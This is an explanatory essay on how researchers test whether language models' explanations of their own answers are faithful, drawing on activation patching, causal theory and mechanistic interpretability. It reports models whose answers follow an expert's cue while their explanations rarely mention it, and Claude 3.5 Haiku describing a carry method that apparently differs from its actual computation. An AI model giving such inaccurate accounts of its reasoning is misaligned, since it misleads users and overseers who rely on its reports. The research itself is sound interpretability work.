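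The two methods also test somewhat different things. Editing the text directly tests whether the answer would have been different had the model written a different step. Patching tests whether the activations at those words carried the step's content to the answer. As Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane acknowledge, a text edit appears in the model's context but a patch doesn't. So the 11-point gap doesn't measure how wrong text editing is.

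Results from one model may not apply to another, even in the same family. Qwen3-4B's patching score stayed between 75 and 79 percent however many lookups the problem required. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 54.8 percent overall, falling from 68.4 percent with two lookups to 29.7 percent with six. The researchers used only runs with a correct answer in the right format, which left 120 of the smaller model's 250 runs and 224 of the larger one's.

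All of these steps came before the answer, so they could have helped produce it. An explanation written afterwards could not have, so an investigator has to ask whether the model drew on whatever produced the answer when it wrote the explanation. A high score on the lookup problems doesn't settle that.

### A score of zero for the same model

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, also tested Qwen3-4B and found no sign that it depended on written reasoning. They gave models one prompt that contained reasoning and another that didn't, then copied activations from the second into the first at the positions of the reasoning. They measured how far this lowered the logarithm of the answer's probability, and compared the drop with the average drop from patching random positions elsewhere. Their index is

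(reasoning drop − random drop) / (reasoning drop + random drop)

with negative values counted as zero. If patching the reasoning causes a drop of 0.6 and patching random positions causes a drop of 0.2, the index is 0.5. Averaged over all layers, Qwen3-4B scored 0.0000 on a set of yes-or-no questions. The highest of the 11 models scored only 0.1230.

This doesn't contradict the 76.9 percent, because the reasoning consisted of facts, sub-questions and evidence from the dataset and wasn't written by the model. The default setting used only 20 questions. The prompt without reasoning was much shorter, so the same position in the two prompts could hold unrelated words. The paper doesn't explain what it copied at positions past the end of the shorter prompt.

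Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also warn that a low score at one layer doesn't prove that the model bypassed the reasoning. An earlier layer may have already moved information from the reasoning to other tokens. The warning applies even more to an average over every layer, because a model that uses its reasoning in only a few layers will have a low average.

The paper's other results vary widely. On 20 primary-school maths problems, the older model DialoGPT-large scored from 0 to 0.868, with five scores of exactly zero. On ten questions about common misconceptions, nearly all the scores were zero. But the "reasoning" in those prompts was just the phrase "Let's think step by step", so the zeros show only that this phrase had little effect. The main results table also lists identical values in every column for two different models, phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, which may be a copying error. The random-position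 control is sensible, but these experiments are weak evidence about whether models use the reasoning they write.

### Comparing an answer with its explanation

Yeo and colleagues applied patching to explanations that models wrote after answering. For each question, they mapped how much a swap at each token and layer affected the answer, then made a second map for the explanation. They scored faithfulness as the cosine similarity of the two maps, on the reasoning that a faithful explanation should depend on the same parts of the calculation as the answer. The score is 1 if the maps have the same pattern and 0 if their patterns are unrelated.

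One of their examples asks whether a sentence that mentions something blue is compatible with another about red curtains. In two versions of Gemma-2 2B, the answer depended heavily on "red curtains". The explanation also depended on those words in the version trained to follow instructions, but the explanation's map was noisier in the version without that training.

The researchers tested both versions of three Gemma-2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights, on 100 questions from each of three tasks. The version trained to follow instructions scored higher in all nine comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. The highest score was 0.51. On two of the tasks, models with higher scores tended to write explanations that another language model rated as more plausible, but the researchers caution that the sample was small.

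A score of 0.51 is hard to interpret. Some tokens and layers probably matter for almost anything a model writes about a question, so the maps would overlap even if the explanation were false. The researchers could have measured this overlap by comparing the answer's map with the map for some other text about the same question, such as a summary, but they report no such comparison. A model could also score well by solving the question again rather than describing how it had reached its answer, since solving it again would depend on the same words. The score also doesn't reflect what the explanation means. A model could depend on "red curtains" for both the answer and the explanation and still write that it had relied on something else.

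### Looking for the expert in the explanation

Eftekharizadeh investigated whether the computation behind a model's explanation of its answer depends on which option the expert named. The expert cue was a known cause to look for because it strongly affected the models' answers, though their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Even Qwen3-8B, which mentioned the expert most often, did so more often when it had resisted the cue (16.7 percent of items) than when it had followed it (3.1 percent).

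For the internal tests, the prompt gave the expert's option as the model's answer and ended with "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The comparison prompt was identical except that the expert named a different wrong option. Since the answer stayed the same, any difference between the two runs had to come from the cue. The main measure was how much the probabilities for the explanation's first token changed.

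Eftekharizadeh looked for internal evidence in three ways, and each produced an encouraging number. The first two tests used only Qwen3-1.7B and didn't go beyond the development stage. The third covered all the models, and Eftekharizadeh fixed its rules before analysing the final data.

One test was a search for a small set of components that carried most of the cue's effect. In earlier work on the answer itself, with a different kind of cue, the top 24 of 476 components had recovered 91 percent of the effect, 2.85 times as much as a matched random set. For the explanation, the top components recovered 2.42 times as much as the random set. On a separate group of items, however, the ratio fell to 1.85, below the preset minimum of 2, and the effect was small compared with its variation from item to item. Components can score well on such a test because they matter for writing fluent text of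 any kind.

Another test copied activations from the answer calculation into the explanation calculation. This shifted the explanation's first-token probabilities by 0.194, about a fifth of the change from swapping the cue itself. But activations from a run in which the expert had named the other option shifted them by 0.189. The two effects should have differed if the activations carried the expert's choice. The positions were misaligned, so activations from the expert's sentence had landed on words of the question. After a correction, the difference between the two effects was −0.0017, with a plausible range of −0.041 to 0.022.

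In the most developed test, Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction, meaning a particular combination of the numbers in an activation, that reflected which option the expert had named. The fitted directions accounted for 94 to 97 percent of the relevant variation in the three main models. Eftekharizadeh then either erased the part of the activation along that direction or replaced it with its value from the run where the expert named the other option. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of swapping the cue itself.

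| Model | Erasing | Replacing | Obstacle to concluding that the model used the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.00% | −0.02% | No detectable effect |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.01% | A tiny effect, and the controls changed the activations by different amounts |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28% | 0.00% | A direction fitted to scrambled labels did most of the same |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.06% | 0.05% | Replacing passed, but it changed the activations far more than the controls did |

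The result for Llama-3.2-3B shows why the choice of control matters. Erasing the cue direction had a clearly larger effect than erasing a random direction typical of the model's activations. Eftekharizadeh also repeated the fitting procedure after randomly relabelling the options that the expert had named. The resulting direction could not contain information about the expert's real choices, yet erasing it reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. The two edits were about the same size, so a difference in edit size doesn't explain the scrambled direction's effect.

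This failure depends partly on the threshold chosen. The rule, set in advance, required a control to reproduce less than half of the effect, allowing for uncertainty. In two of the three repetitions, the real direction still had a reliably larger effect than the scrambled one. Scrambling also changed which pairs of options the procedure compared, so the control wasn't perfectly matched. There may be an effect specific to the expert's choice, but it would be only about 0.1% as large as the effect of swapping the cue.

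The fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the rule when the direction was replaced but not when it was erased. The real replacement changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled control did, and about twelve times as much as the random one, so its larger effect could be due to the size of the change. The design is also ambiguous for all four models, because when the expert switches to a different option, the expert also stops agreeing with the answer the model has to explain. A model might respond to the disagreement without tracking which option the expert named.

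Eftekharizadeh reports the pass alongside these problems and did not change the rule afterwards. An earlier result for the same model shows why this is good practice. Erasing the direction had a small but statistically reliable effect on a preliminary set of items, but on the final set the effect was no longer reliable and had the opposite sign.

### Why failure means "not established"

The explanations may still have used the cue despite these failures. The direction test changed the activation of only the last token before the answer, at layer 2 or 3. If the model reads the expert's letter directly from the expert's sentence when it writes its explanation, the test would miss this dependence because the edit leaves that sentence and its activations unchanged.

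The explanation could also depend on the cue through several tokens at once, through attention, or in a form that no single direction captures. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the expert's choice was easiest to read, which tends to be an early layer, close to the words of the prompt, but the model may use the information somewhere else. Choosing the layer where an edit had the greatest effect would have caused a different problem, because searching enough layers is likely to turn up an effect by chance.

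Swapping the cue slightly changed the probabilities for the explanation's first token, while the answer stayed the same. So the explanation depended at least a little on the expert's sentence, as it might on almost any word in the prompt. The tests did not establish how the sentence affected the explanation, or whether the explanation reused what had produced the answer.

Positive results should also be interpreted carefully. The edits were so small that they rarely changed the written explanation. In one set of tests on Qwen3-1.7B, 1,126 of 1,164 measurements of the text showed exactly zero effect. Even a clear pass on first-token probabilities would not have shown that the expert's influence reached the words a user reads. Some of the explanations were also artificial, because the model had to justify the expert's option even when it had not chosen it, as happened in nearly half of the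 full set of items for Llama-3.2-1B.

None of this makes the cue's effect on the answer less certain, because rerunning the model without the cue establishes that effect directly. An explanation that denies the expert had any influence is still false. Internal access is needed to show that the model also used information about the real cause when it generated its explanation. How much detail about the mechanism an everyday explanation has to get right is a separate question.

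### Patching results as an answer key

Patching can also supply the ground truth for a different kind of self-explanation, in which a model describes what happens when someone patches a particular activation. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to give these descriptions. Each model described the results of patching itself better than the other model did after training on the same results, and better than it had before training.

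This is some evidence of privileged access, though a model may find activations like its own easier to interpret. Leaving out which layer or token the patch affected made almost no difference, perhaps because the model could infer this from the activation. The task is also very different from ordinary self-explanation. A model that can predict the result of a patch won't necessarily mention the expert when a user asks why it chose C.

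### What these models can tell us about others

The largest model in these experiments, Gemma-2 27B, is much smaller than the leading commercial systems, and the most carefully controlled tests used models with no more than 8 billion weights. The lookup problems and expert cues were artificial, which made the causes easier to check. A bias learned during training may be spread over more components, and there may be no sentence in the prompt that researchers could delete to remove it. The papers by Eftekharizadeh and by Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane are preprints from September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to repeat the work.

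Outsiders can't run these tests on leading closed models, so they have to rely on the developers, or anyone the developers give access to, for claims about what happens inside those models.

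## When more than one cause was enough

Removing a factor and rerunning the model can make a real cause look irrelevant. Suppose an expert recommends option C, a clue in the passage also points to C, and either one is enough to make the model choose C. If an investigator deletes one, the model still chooses C because of the other. An explanation that credits the expert therefore fails the test, as does one that credits the clue, even though both could be true.

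| Expert recommends C | Clue points to C | Answer if either is enough | Chance of C in a less tidy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | C | 95% |
| No | Yes | C | 90% |
| Yes | No | C | 90% |
| No | No | Another option | 20% |

The less tidy model has the same problem. Removing either factor alone lowers the chance of C by 5 percentage points, but removing both lowers it by 75. An investigator who tests one factor at a time and requires a drop of 20 points would dismiss both.

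Experimenters partly avoid the problem by having the expert recommend a wrong option, as Eftekharizadeh did, because the question itself then seldom gives a capable model a strong reason to choose that option. Many also score only the items where the hint changed the answer. Both choices leave out the common case where the expert is right and the model might have reached the same answer alone.

### Two rocks and one bottle

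Philosophers discuss this problem with a story about two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024), they throw at the same time and the rocks shatter the bottle together. Philosophers call this overdetermination, because both causes produce the outcome and either would have been enough alone. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015), Billy's aim is just as good, but Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before his arrives. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome and stops a backup that would otherwise have produced it.

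In both versions, the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, but Billy helps to break it only in the first. Dyrkolbotn (2017) writes in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that the exact meanings of "preemption" and "overdetermination" tend to be elusive, and defines both terms without presupposing any one theory of causation.

A language model could choose C in either way. One model might work out what the clue implies, note the expert's opinion, and add the two together. Another might adopt the expert's letter and use the clue only when there is no expert. Both would produce the first three columns of the table above, so an investigator who can only edit the prompt might not be able to tell them apart. Yet the explanation "I chose C because of the clue" is true of the first model and false of the second.

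### Two ways to repair the test

One repair is to count a factor as a cause if some set of conditions, all of which actually held, was sufficient for the outcome with the factor and insufficient without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) credits the idea to the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, and its detailed form to Wright, who called it the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". In the top row of the table, the clue alone is a sufficient set, and removing it leaves an empty set, which is insufficient. The clue was therefore a cause, and so was the expert, by the same reasoning. If the model had needed both, the sufficient set would have contained both, and each would still have passed.

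*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) says that Wright regarded this as a weaker kind of necessity than the usual counterfactual test requires. The clue only has to be necessary for one set to be sufficient, even if other sets are also sufficient.

A known weakness of the test is that it doesn't define "sufficient". *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) makes this objection and argues that a definition requires a formal model of what depends on what. In the second version of the rock story, for example, Billy's accurate throw seems sufficient to break the bottle, so he seems to pass the test even though his rock never touched the bottle. We could add the condition that no other rock gets there first, but then we are already describing how the causes interact.

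The other repair starts with such a model. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl represent a situation by variables and by equations that show how each variable depends on the others. Halpern's modified version of their definition has three conditions. A factor X was a cause of an outcome if

1. X and the outcome both happened;
2. there is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that the outcome would not have happened if X had been different and those variables had kept their actual values;
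3. no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In the preemption case, suppose we include a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle, which it doesn't. If we hold that variable fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Holding a variable fixed never makes Billy's throw matter in this way. For the model that adopts the expert's letter, the corresponding variable is whether the clue reached the answer. If we hold it at "no" and delete the expert, the answer changes, so the expert was the cause and the clue was not.

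The definition is stricter in the top row of our table when both factors are at work, and it counts neither as a cause alone. The expert and the clue both favoured C, so holding the clue at its actual value keeps the answer at C whatever happens to the expert. The pair is a cause, because changing both changes the answer, and Halpern calls each member "part of a cause". Two earlier versions of the definition let us suppose that the clue was absent, and under those versions each factor is a cause. Halpern sees an advantage in the newer result, because it distinguishes a case where either factor was enough from one where the outcome needed both.

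An anonymous reviewer of Halpern's paper suggested a difficulty, which Halpern illustrates with a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would have started. If we add variables for whether the fire began through lightning alone, the match alone or both, then lightning and the match each become full causes. If we add only the variable for the match alone, the lightning becomes the sole cause and the match is no longer a cause, even though the fire is the same. Halpern replies that this is a feature of the definition, because our choice of variables shows what we want to know about how the fire came about. His reply is reasonable for forest fires, where people have different interests, but less satisfactory in a dispute over a self-explanation, where each side could choose variables that favour its own answer. An investigator should therefore fix the variables before testing,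 and with white-box access she can check that the model computes something corresponding to each one.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), which builds on Halpern's version, cites Beckers's 2025 extension of these definitions to systems that involve chance, such as language models when they sample.

### When a person names the other cause

Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people may have been right to name another influence as more important, because the experimental factors may often have been necessary for a response but not sufficient. In the word-pair study, for example, some students attributed their answers to their mothers' choice of detergent.

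Suppose half the students had Tide at home. Without the word pair, 18 percent of those students say "Tide", compared with 2 percent of the rest. With the pair, the rates are 36 and 4 percent. These invented rates average 10 percent without the pair and 20 percent with it, as in the study. For a student who had Tide at home and saw the pair, not seeing the pair would have lowered the chance of saying "Tide" from 36 to 18 percent. Not having Tide at home would have lowered it to 4 percent, assuming the two groups were otherwise alike. So a student who credits his mother's choice of detergent has named the more important cause, and he is wrong only if he adds that the pair had no effect.

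Preemption raises a different problem, which concerns students who would have said "Tide" anyway. A group experiment counts them as unaffected by the pair, because they would have given the same answer without it. But the pair may have brought the word to mind before they could think of the box at home. In that case the pair did produce the answer, and a student who credited it would be right. The probability of necessity therefore doesn't set an upper limit on how many answers the pair produced. Group rates can't identify these students either, because the rates are the same whether the pair preempted the thought of the box or did nothing.

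### Backups inside a language model

Researchers have found something like a waiting backup in language models by removing components. They replace a component's output with zeros, an average, or its output on other text, and see how the model's answer changes. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the bag to". Attention heads are the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens, and the researchers found a few that move the remaining name, "Anna", to the output. When they removed these "name mover heads", other heads that don't normally move the name began to do so, and they called these "backup name mover heads".

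In an invented example, a component adds 3 units to the score for "Anna", which the model converts into a probability. When a researcher removes the component, a backup that had been adding nothing adds 2.5. The score falls by only 0.5, so a researcher who judges the component by that drop will greatly underestimate how much it contributed to the original answer.

The small drop could also come from a counterweight rather than a waiting backup. Suppose a later component subtracts 2.5 units in response to the 3 units the first component adds. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score again falls by 0.5. The table shows how the two cases differ.

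| Intervention | Waiting backup | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | 3 | 0.5 |
| Remove the first component | Falls by 0.5 | Falls by 0.5 |
| Remove only the second component | No change | Rises by 2.5 |
| Remove both | Falls by 3 | Falls by 0.5 |
| Remove the first and freeze the second at its original value | Falls by 3 | Falls by 3 |

Both arrangements seem to exist. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed layers one at a time from a model with 7 billion weights as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. When they removed an attention layer, a later one often increased its contribution. Some late layers that normally lowered the score of the most likely token also lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had suspected that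 backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a model. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because their model was trained without dropout.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from several models processing ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. In our invented case, self-repair is 2.5 whether the second component is a backup or a counterweight, so this measure can't distinguish them.

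Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better after losing the head. Part of the repair came from rescaling rather than from other components taking over. Models rescale their activations before calculating the final scores, and removing a head often makes the total smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. By a rough estimate, this made up for 30 percent of a head's direct contribution. They had first assumed that models were repairing themselves on purpose, but came to suspect that many cases were side effects of putting a model into a state that no input would produce.

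Recent papers disagree about how much of the effect to attribute to backups. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found both kinds of head in the circuit for completing names. When the name movers are removed, backup heads attend more to the name and copy it, while heads that had been suppressing the name attend less to it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposition to a removed component comes from a connection that is already active in the unaltered model. Of the heads it could reach on the names task, all seven that fitted its formula were counterweights. The paper appeared only this month, and that result doesn't cover heads that don't fit the formula.

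*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backups by removing a known set of components and finding which others then become more important. In our example, removing the backup has no effect while the first component is in place, but causes a drop of 2.5 units after that component is removed. The method also tests whether the candidates it finds compensate for the removed components. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), however, removed the circuit it had identified for distinguishing living from non-living things in four models, then repeated the search and found almost nothing to replace it. According to the paper, a backup could still be spread over many more connections, or a different search might find it.

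McGrath and colleagues asked whether the component responsible for an output is the one that acts in the intact model or the one that compensates after its removal, and suggested Halpern's work as a way to approach the question. If the backup stays inactive until the first component is removed, Halpern's approach clearly identifies the first component as responsible. The backup was at zero in the original run, so it contributed nothing to the original answer, and removing the first component while holding the backup at zero lowers the output by 3 units.

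Freezing gives a more doubtful result for a counterweight, and Halpern discusses the reason using another story. A bodyguard puts an antidote in some coffee. An assassin then poisons the coffee, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the definition makes the antidote a cause of his survival. But without the antidote there would have been no poison. Halpern replies that we should disregard imagined situations much less normal than the actual one, and an assassin who poisons coffee with no antidote in it contradicts the story. A counterweight frozen at −2.5 with nothing to counter is abnormal in the same way. The drop of 0.5 is then a better guide than 3 to what the component and its consequences added to the answer.

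There is less evidence for two causes acting at once. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls overdetermination ubiquitous in biological and artificial neural networks. Mueller also considers redundancy common, but wrote in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Several components usually add to an effect, so removing any one of them measurably reduces that effect. The two statements are compatible if "redundancy" means only that a model can lose some parts without much harm. Neither shows how often an expert and a clue would each have been enough to produce an answer.

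### Finding causes that single removals miss

The investigator needs only the four prompts in the first table to test the expert and the clue. Removing both shows whether the answer depended on the pair, and restoring just one shows whether it was enough to produce the answer.

Restoring one cause by itself can reveal a causal route that we would miss by removing it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates this with a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either holds a 1. An account of the network that includes only A, only B, or both predicts every output correctly. Preferring the simplest account would rule out the correct one, which includes both. But if we set B to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, and we can't explain that output with an account that leaves out B.

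The direction of activation patching matters for the same reason. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that patching from the altered run into the clean one cannot find every member of a group where any one is enough, and that patching the other way cannot find every member of a group where all are necessary. An investigator therefore needs both removal and restoration. For a prompt with ten factors, this means removing each factor separately from the full prompt and restoring each separately to a prompt with none of them, which takes 22 prompts including the two baselines.

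Even testing each factor both by removing it and by restoring it alone can miss the causes. Suppose the model chooses C if an expert recommends it and has relevant credentials, or if the passage contains a clue and a definition that makes sense of it. All four are present. Removing any one leaves the other pair intact, so the model still chooses C. Restoring any one alone doesn't complete a pair, so the model doesn't choose C. In both tests, none of the four appears to matter. To find the causes, the investigator has to remove or restore at least two at a time.

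The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten factors make 45 pairs and 1,024 possible subsets. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but they make 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single factor is a cause under his definition belongs to a class of problems with no known method that is always fast. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time. He also suggests more varied test inputs, because two components that do the same thing on one kind of question may differ on another. He argues against accepting a few missed causes. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single removals will keep missing the same kinds.

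Joint removal and restoration can't show whether the clue was active in the original run or would have taken effect only without the expert. To find out, the investigator deletes the expert but holds the activations that carry the clue's implication at the values they had when both were present. If the answer changes, the clue did not contribute enough to produce C in the original run. If the answer stays at C, the clue was active and sufficient. The investigator must first find those activations, and a mistake in identifying them could make an active clue look inactive.

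### What the result allows a model to claim

The same explanation can be true or false depending on how the two causes were arranged.

| The model's claim | Both active, either enough | Expert active, clue only waiting | Both active, both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The clue helped lead me to C." | True | False | True |
| "Without the clue, I would not have chosen C." | False | False | True |
| "I would have chosen C without the expert." | True | True | False |
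| "The expert had no influence on my answer." | False | False | False |

If the clue was one of several active causes that were each sufficient, an investigator can accept it as a true reason but not as the only one. She can't reject it just because the answer stayed the same when the clue was deleted. Listeners may also mistake the third claim for the fourth. A model's statement that it would have chosen C anyway can be true even when the expert's recommendation produced the answer.

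The claim that the chooser would have been much less likely to pick Amara if she had two years of experience instead of six is false if her references would have been enough on their own. To allow for this, an investigator should write down a second claim before running any tests, for instance that Amara's six years of experience would have been enough even if her references were no better than Ben's. The investigator can then edit both files to match that claim and test it.

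Someone deciding how far to rely on the model may care more about what it does when its reasons conflict. The investigator can test this by changing the expert's recommendation to B while the clue still points to C. If the model switches to B, users should be wary of its answers whenever a prompt cites an expert. But the switch doesn't show that the expert's recommendation alone produced the original answer, when the expert and the clue both pointed to C.

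## Matching an explanation in words to a mechanism

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two parallel paths. One estimates the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60, which gives a number near 92. The other works out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a 6 and a 9 make a number ending in 5. Together they give the model's answer, 95, which is the number near 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens.

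The researchers found the two paths by studying features, which are patterns in the activations that respond to a recognisable property of the text. They gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The model used the same features whether they asked the question in ordinary words or wrote it as a bare sum.

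They also intervened on one of the last-digit features while the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model seems to work out the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature to produce last digits. It is less certain what else the model does, because Anthropic describes its method as showing only part of what happens. The part it doesn't show could include a carrying step.

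Other models may add differently. According to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a curve like a spiral staircase, and add two numbers by combining their positions on it. The paper calls this the "Clock" algorithm. On a dial with ten marks, for instance, moving nine marks forward from 6 lands on 5, the last digit of 6 + 9.

### A false account or a coarse one?

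One could call Claude's explanation false because it describes steps that apparently didn't happen in that order. The school method starts with the ones, because the tens can't be finished without the carry. In the model, the path that estimates the size of the answer doesn't need the last digit first. The explanation's likely origin also counts against it. The researchers point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to add through a different process. Claude might well have given the same explanation however it had reached 95.

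Claude's explanation is arguably true, because a coarse description can be accurate while leaving out the details. Someone who says that a pocket calculator added 36 and 59 is right, even though the calculator worked in binary. The explanation also fully justifies the answer and correctly implies how the answer depends on the question. If we change 59 to 53, the ones no longer reach ten, and the first digit of the answer falls from 9 to 8.

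This defence is too weak, because every correct method of addition gives 95 for the first sum and 89 for the second, so an explanation that is true only in this sense is true of any machine that can add. By mentioning a carry, Claude made a more specific claim. That claim could be true if something in the model records whether the ones reached ten, and if the first digit of the answer depends on that record. The record wouldn't need to resemble a small 1 written above a column, or even to come before the work on the tens. We could look for it with an experiment, but only if we know what would make part of a model count as a carry.

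### When a coarse account is correct

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, offer an answer. A coarse account has variables, such as the carry. A mapping assigns each variable to some internal parts of the network, and translates the activity of those parts into a value of the variable. The account is correct if intervening on its variables has the same effect as intervening on the matching parts. In their notation,

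τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the coarse account, *i* is an intervention on the network, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the account. The function τ translates the network's state into the account's terms. Altering the network, running it and translating the result should give the same result as altering the account and running that. If this holds for every intervention under consideration, the account is a causal abstraction of the network.

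Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. One account is that it adds *a* and *b* first, then *c*, and another is that it adds *b* and *c* first, then *a*. Both accounts predict the right answer to every sum, so the network's answers can't show which is correct. To find out, an investigator picks an internal part that might hold the intermediate sum. She runs the network on 10, 20 and 40 and saves the activity of that part. Then she runs it on 1, 2 and 3, which normally gives 6, and inserts the saved activity.

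| What the part holds | Calculation after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 30 + 3 | 33 |
| *b* + *c* | 1 + 60 | 61 |
| The whole sum | 70 | 70 |
| Nothing the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 | 6 |

This swap is activation patching with an exact prediction attached. Since nobody can try every possible pair of inputs, researchers test a sample and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the account predicts:

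accuracy = swaps with the predicted output / all swaps tested

If 91 of 100 swaps give the predicted output, the accuracy is 0.91. The score needs a baseline because a worthless account may score about 0.5 when a network can give only two answers.

Real networks seldom store a variable in its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that determines whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. For example, the correct answer for two different shapes followed by two different faces is "yes", because the objects in each pair differ. An obvious account is that the network computes whether the first pair match, computes whether the second pair match, and compares the results. An earlier study couldn't find groups of neurons that corresponded to the first two variables. It found both variables after rotating the axes along which it measured the activations, so that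 each variable could be a mixture of many neurons.

Researchers usually find such a rotation with distributed alignment search, in which a computer adjusts the rotation until swaps produce the outputs the account predicts. This makes the search practical, but it also means the mapping was trained to make the account succeed.

### Several accounts of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether these standards leave only one explanation of what a network does. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and output 1 if either check passes.

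The network was small enough for the researchers to search exhaustively for circuits, meaning subsets of its neurons and connections. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly on its own. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations as a series of logical steps, all consistent with the activity of its neurons. The researchers then started with two candidate accounts and looked for places in the network that matched them. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each account.

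The problem got worse as the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but the number stopped falling at about four functions.

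These counts exaggerate the difficulty for self-explanations. Méloux and colleagues count the same steps performed in two different places in the network as two incompatible explanations. A model's statement that it carried the 1 doesn't specify which neurons did so, so it could be true wherever they were. Some of the circuits may also be spare copies, each sufficient to produce the answer. But different accounts of the steps are still a problem, because a self-explanation usually describes the steps. The networks were far simpler than a language model, though the researchers reasonably reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

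A mechanism can also be described in terms other than circuits. Barez and colleagues mention studies from the 1990s that described networks as moving between a limited number of states while processing a sentence. Two correct descriptions of a mechanism could therefore use quite different terms, and a self-explanation might fit one much better than the other.

Perhaps we don't need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different underlying quantities but predict the same motions. On a pragmatic view, any account that lets us predict and control a model is good enough. That may satisfy an engineer, but it won't settle whether Claude carried the 1. If accounts with and without a carry both pass every test, the tests haven't established either.

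### When the mapping does the work

A mapping that is too flexible can make a false explanation fit a mechanism. Philosophers met this problem long before language models, in trying to define when a physical system carries out a computation. Under an early definition, a system does so if we can pair its states with the computation's states in the right order. Critics argued that such pairings are too easy to find, and many philosophers concluded that the definition needed stricter conditions.

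Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a modern version of the objection. If there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be, almost any account of a task fits any network that performs it. The proof assumes that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input and has some possible state that would lead to each output. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then do the computation itself, by identifying the input from the activations, computing what the account predicts, and choosing activations that make the network produce that output.

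The researchers showed that this can happen in practice. Some of their models were untrained, with random weights, and couldn't complete sentences like the one about Anna, Tom and the bag at all. With a flexible mapping, an account of how to choose the name still reached 100 percent accuracy on these models. Flexible mappings also changed the results for the network that compares pairs of objects. With rotations, the decisions about each pair were much harder to find in the third layer than in the earlier ones, but with flexible mappings they seemed about equally present in every layer.

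One remedy is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, which combine activations by weighted addition. In a larger model, the accuracy of linear mappings rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most flexible mapping was almost perfect from the start. But linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, which suggests that they too can compute part of the answer. This restriction also assumes that models store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable in a large pretrained language model that was stored nonlinearly, though other researchers have found exceptions in small networks.

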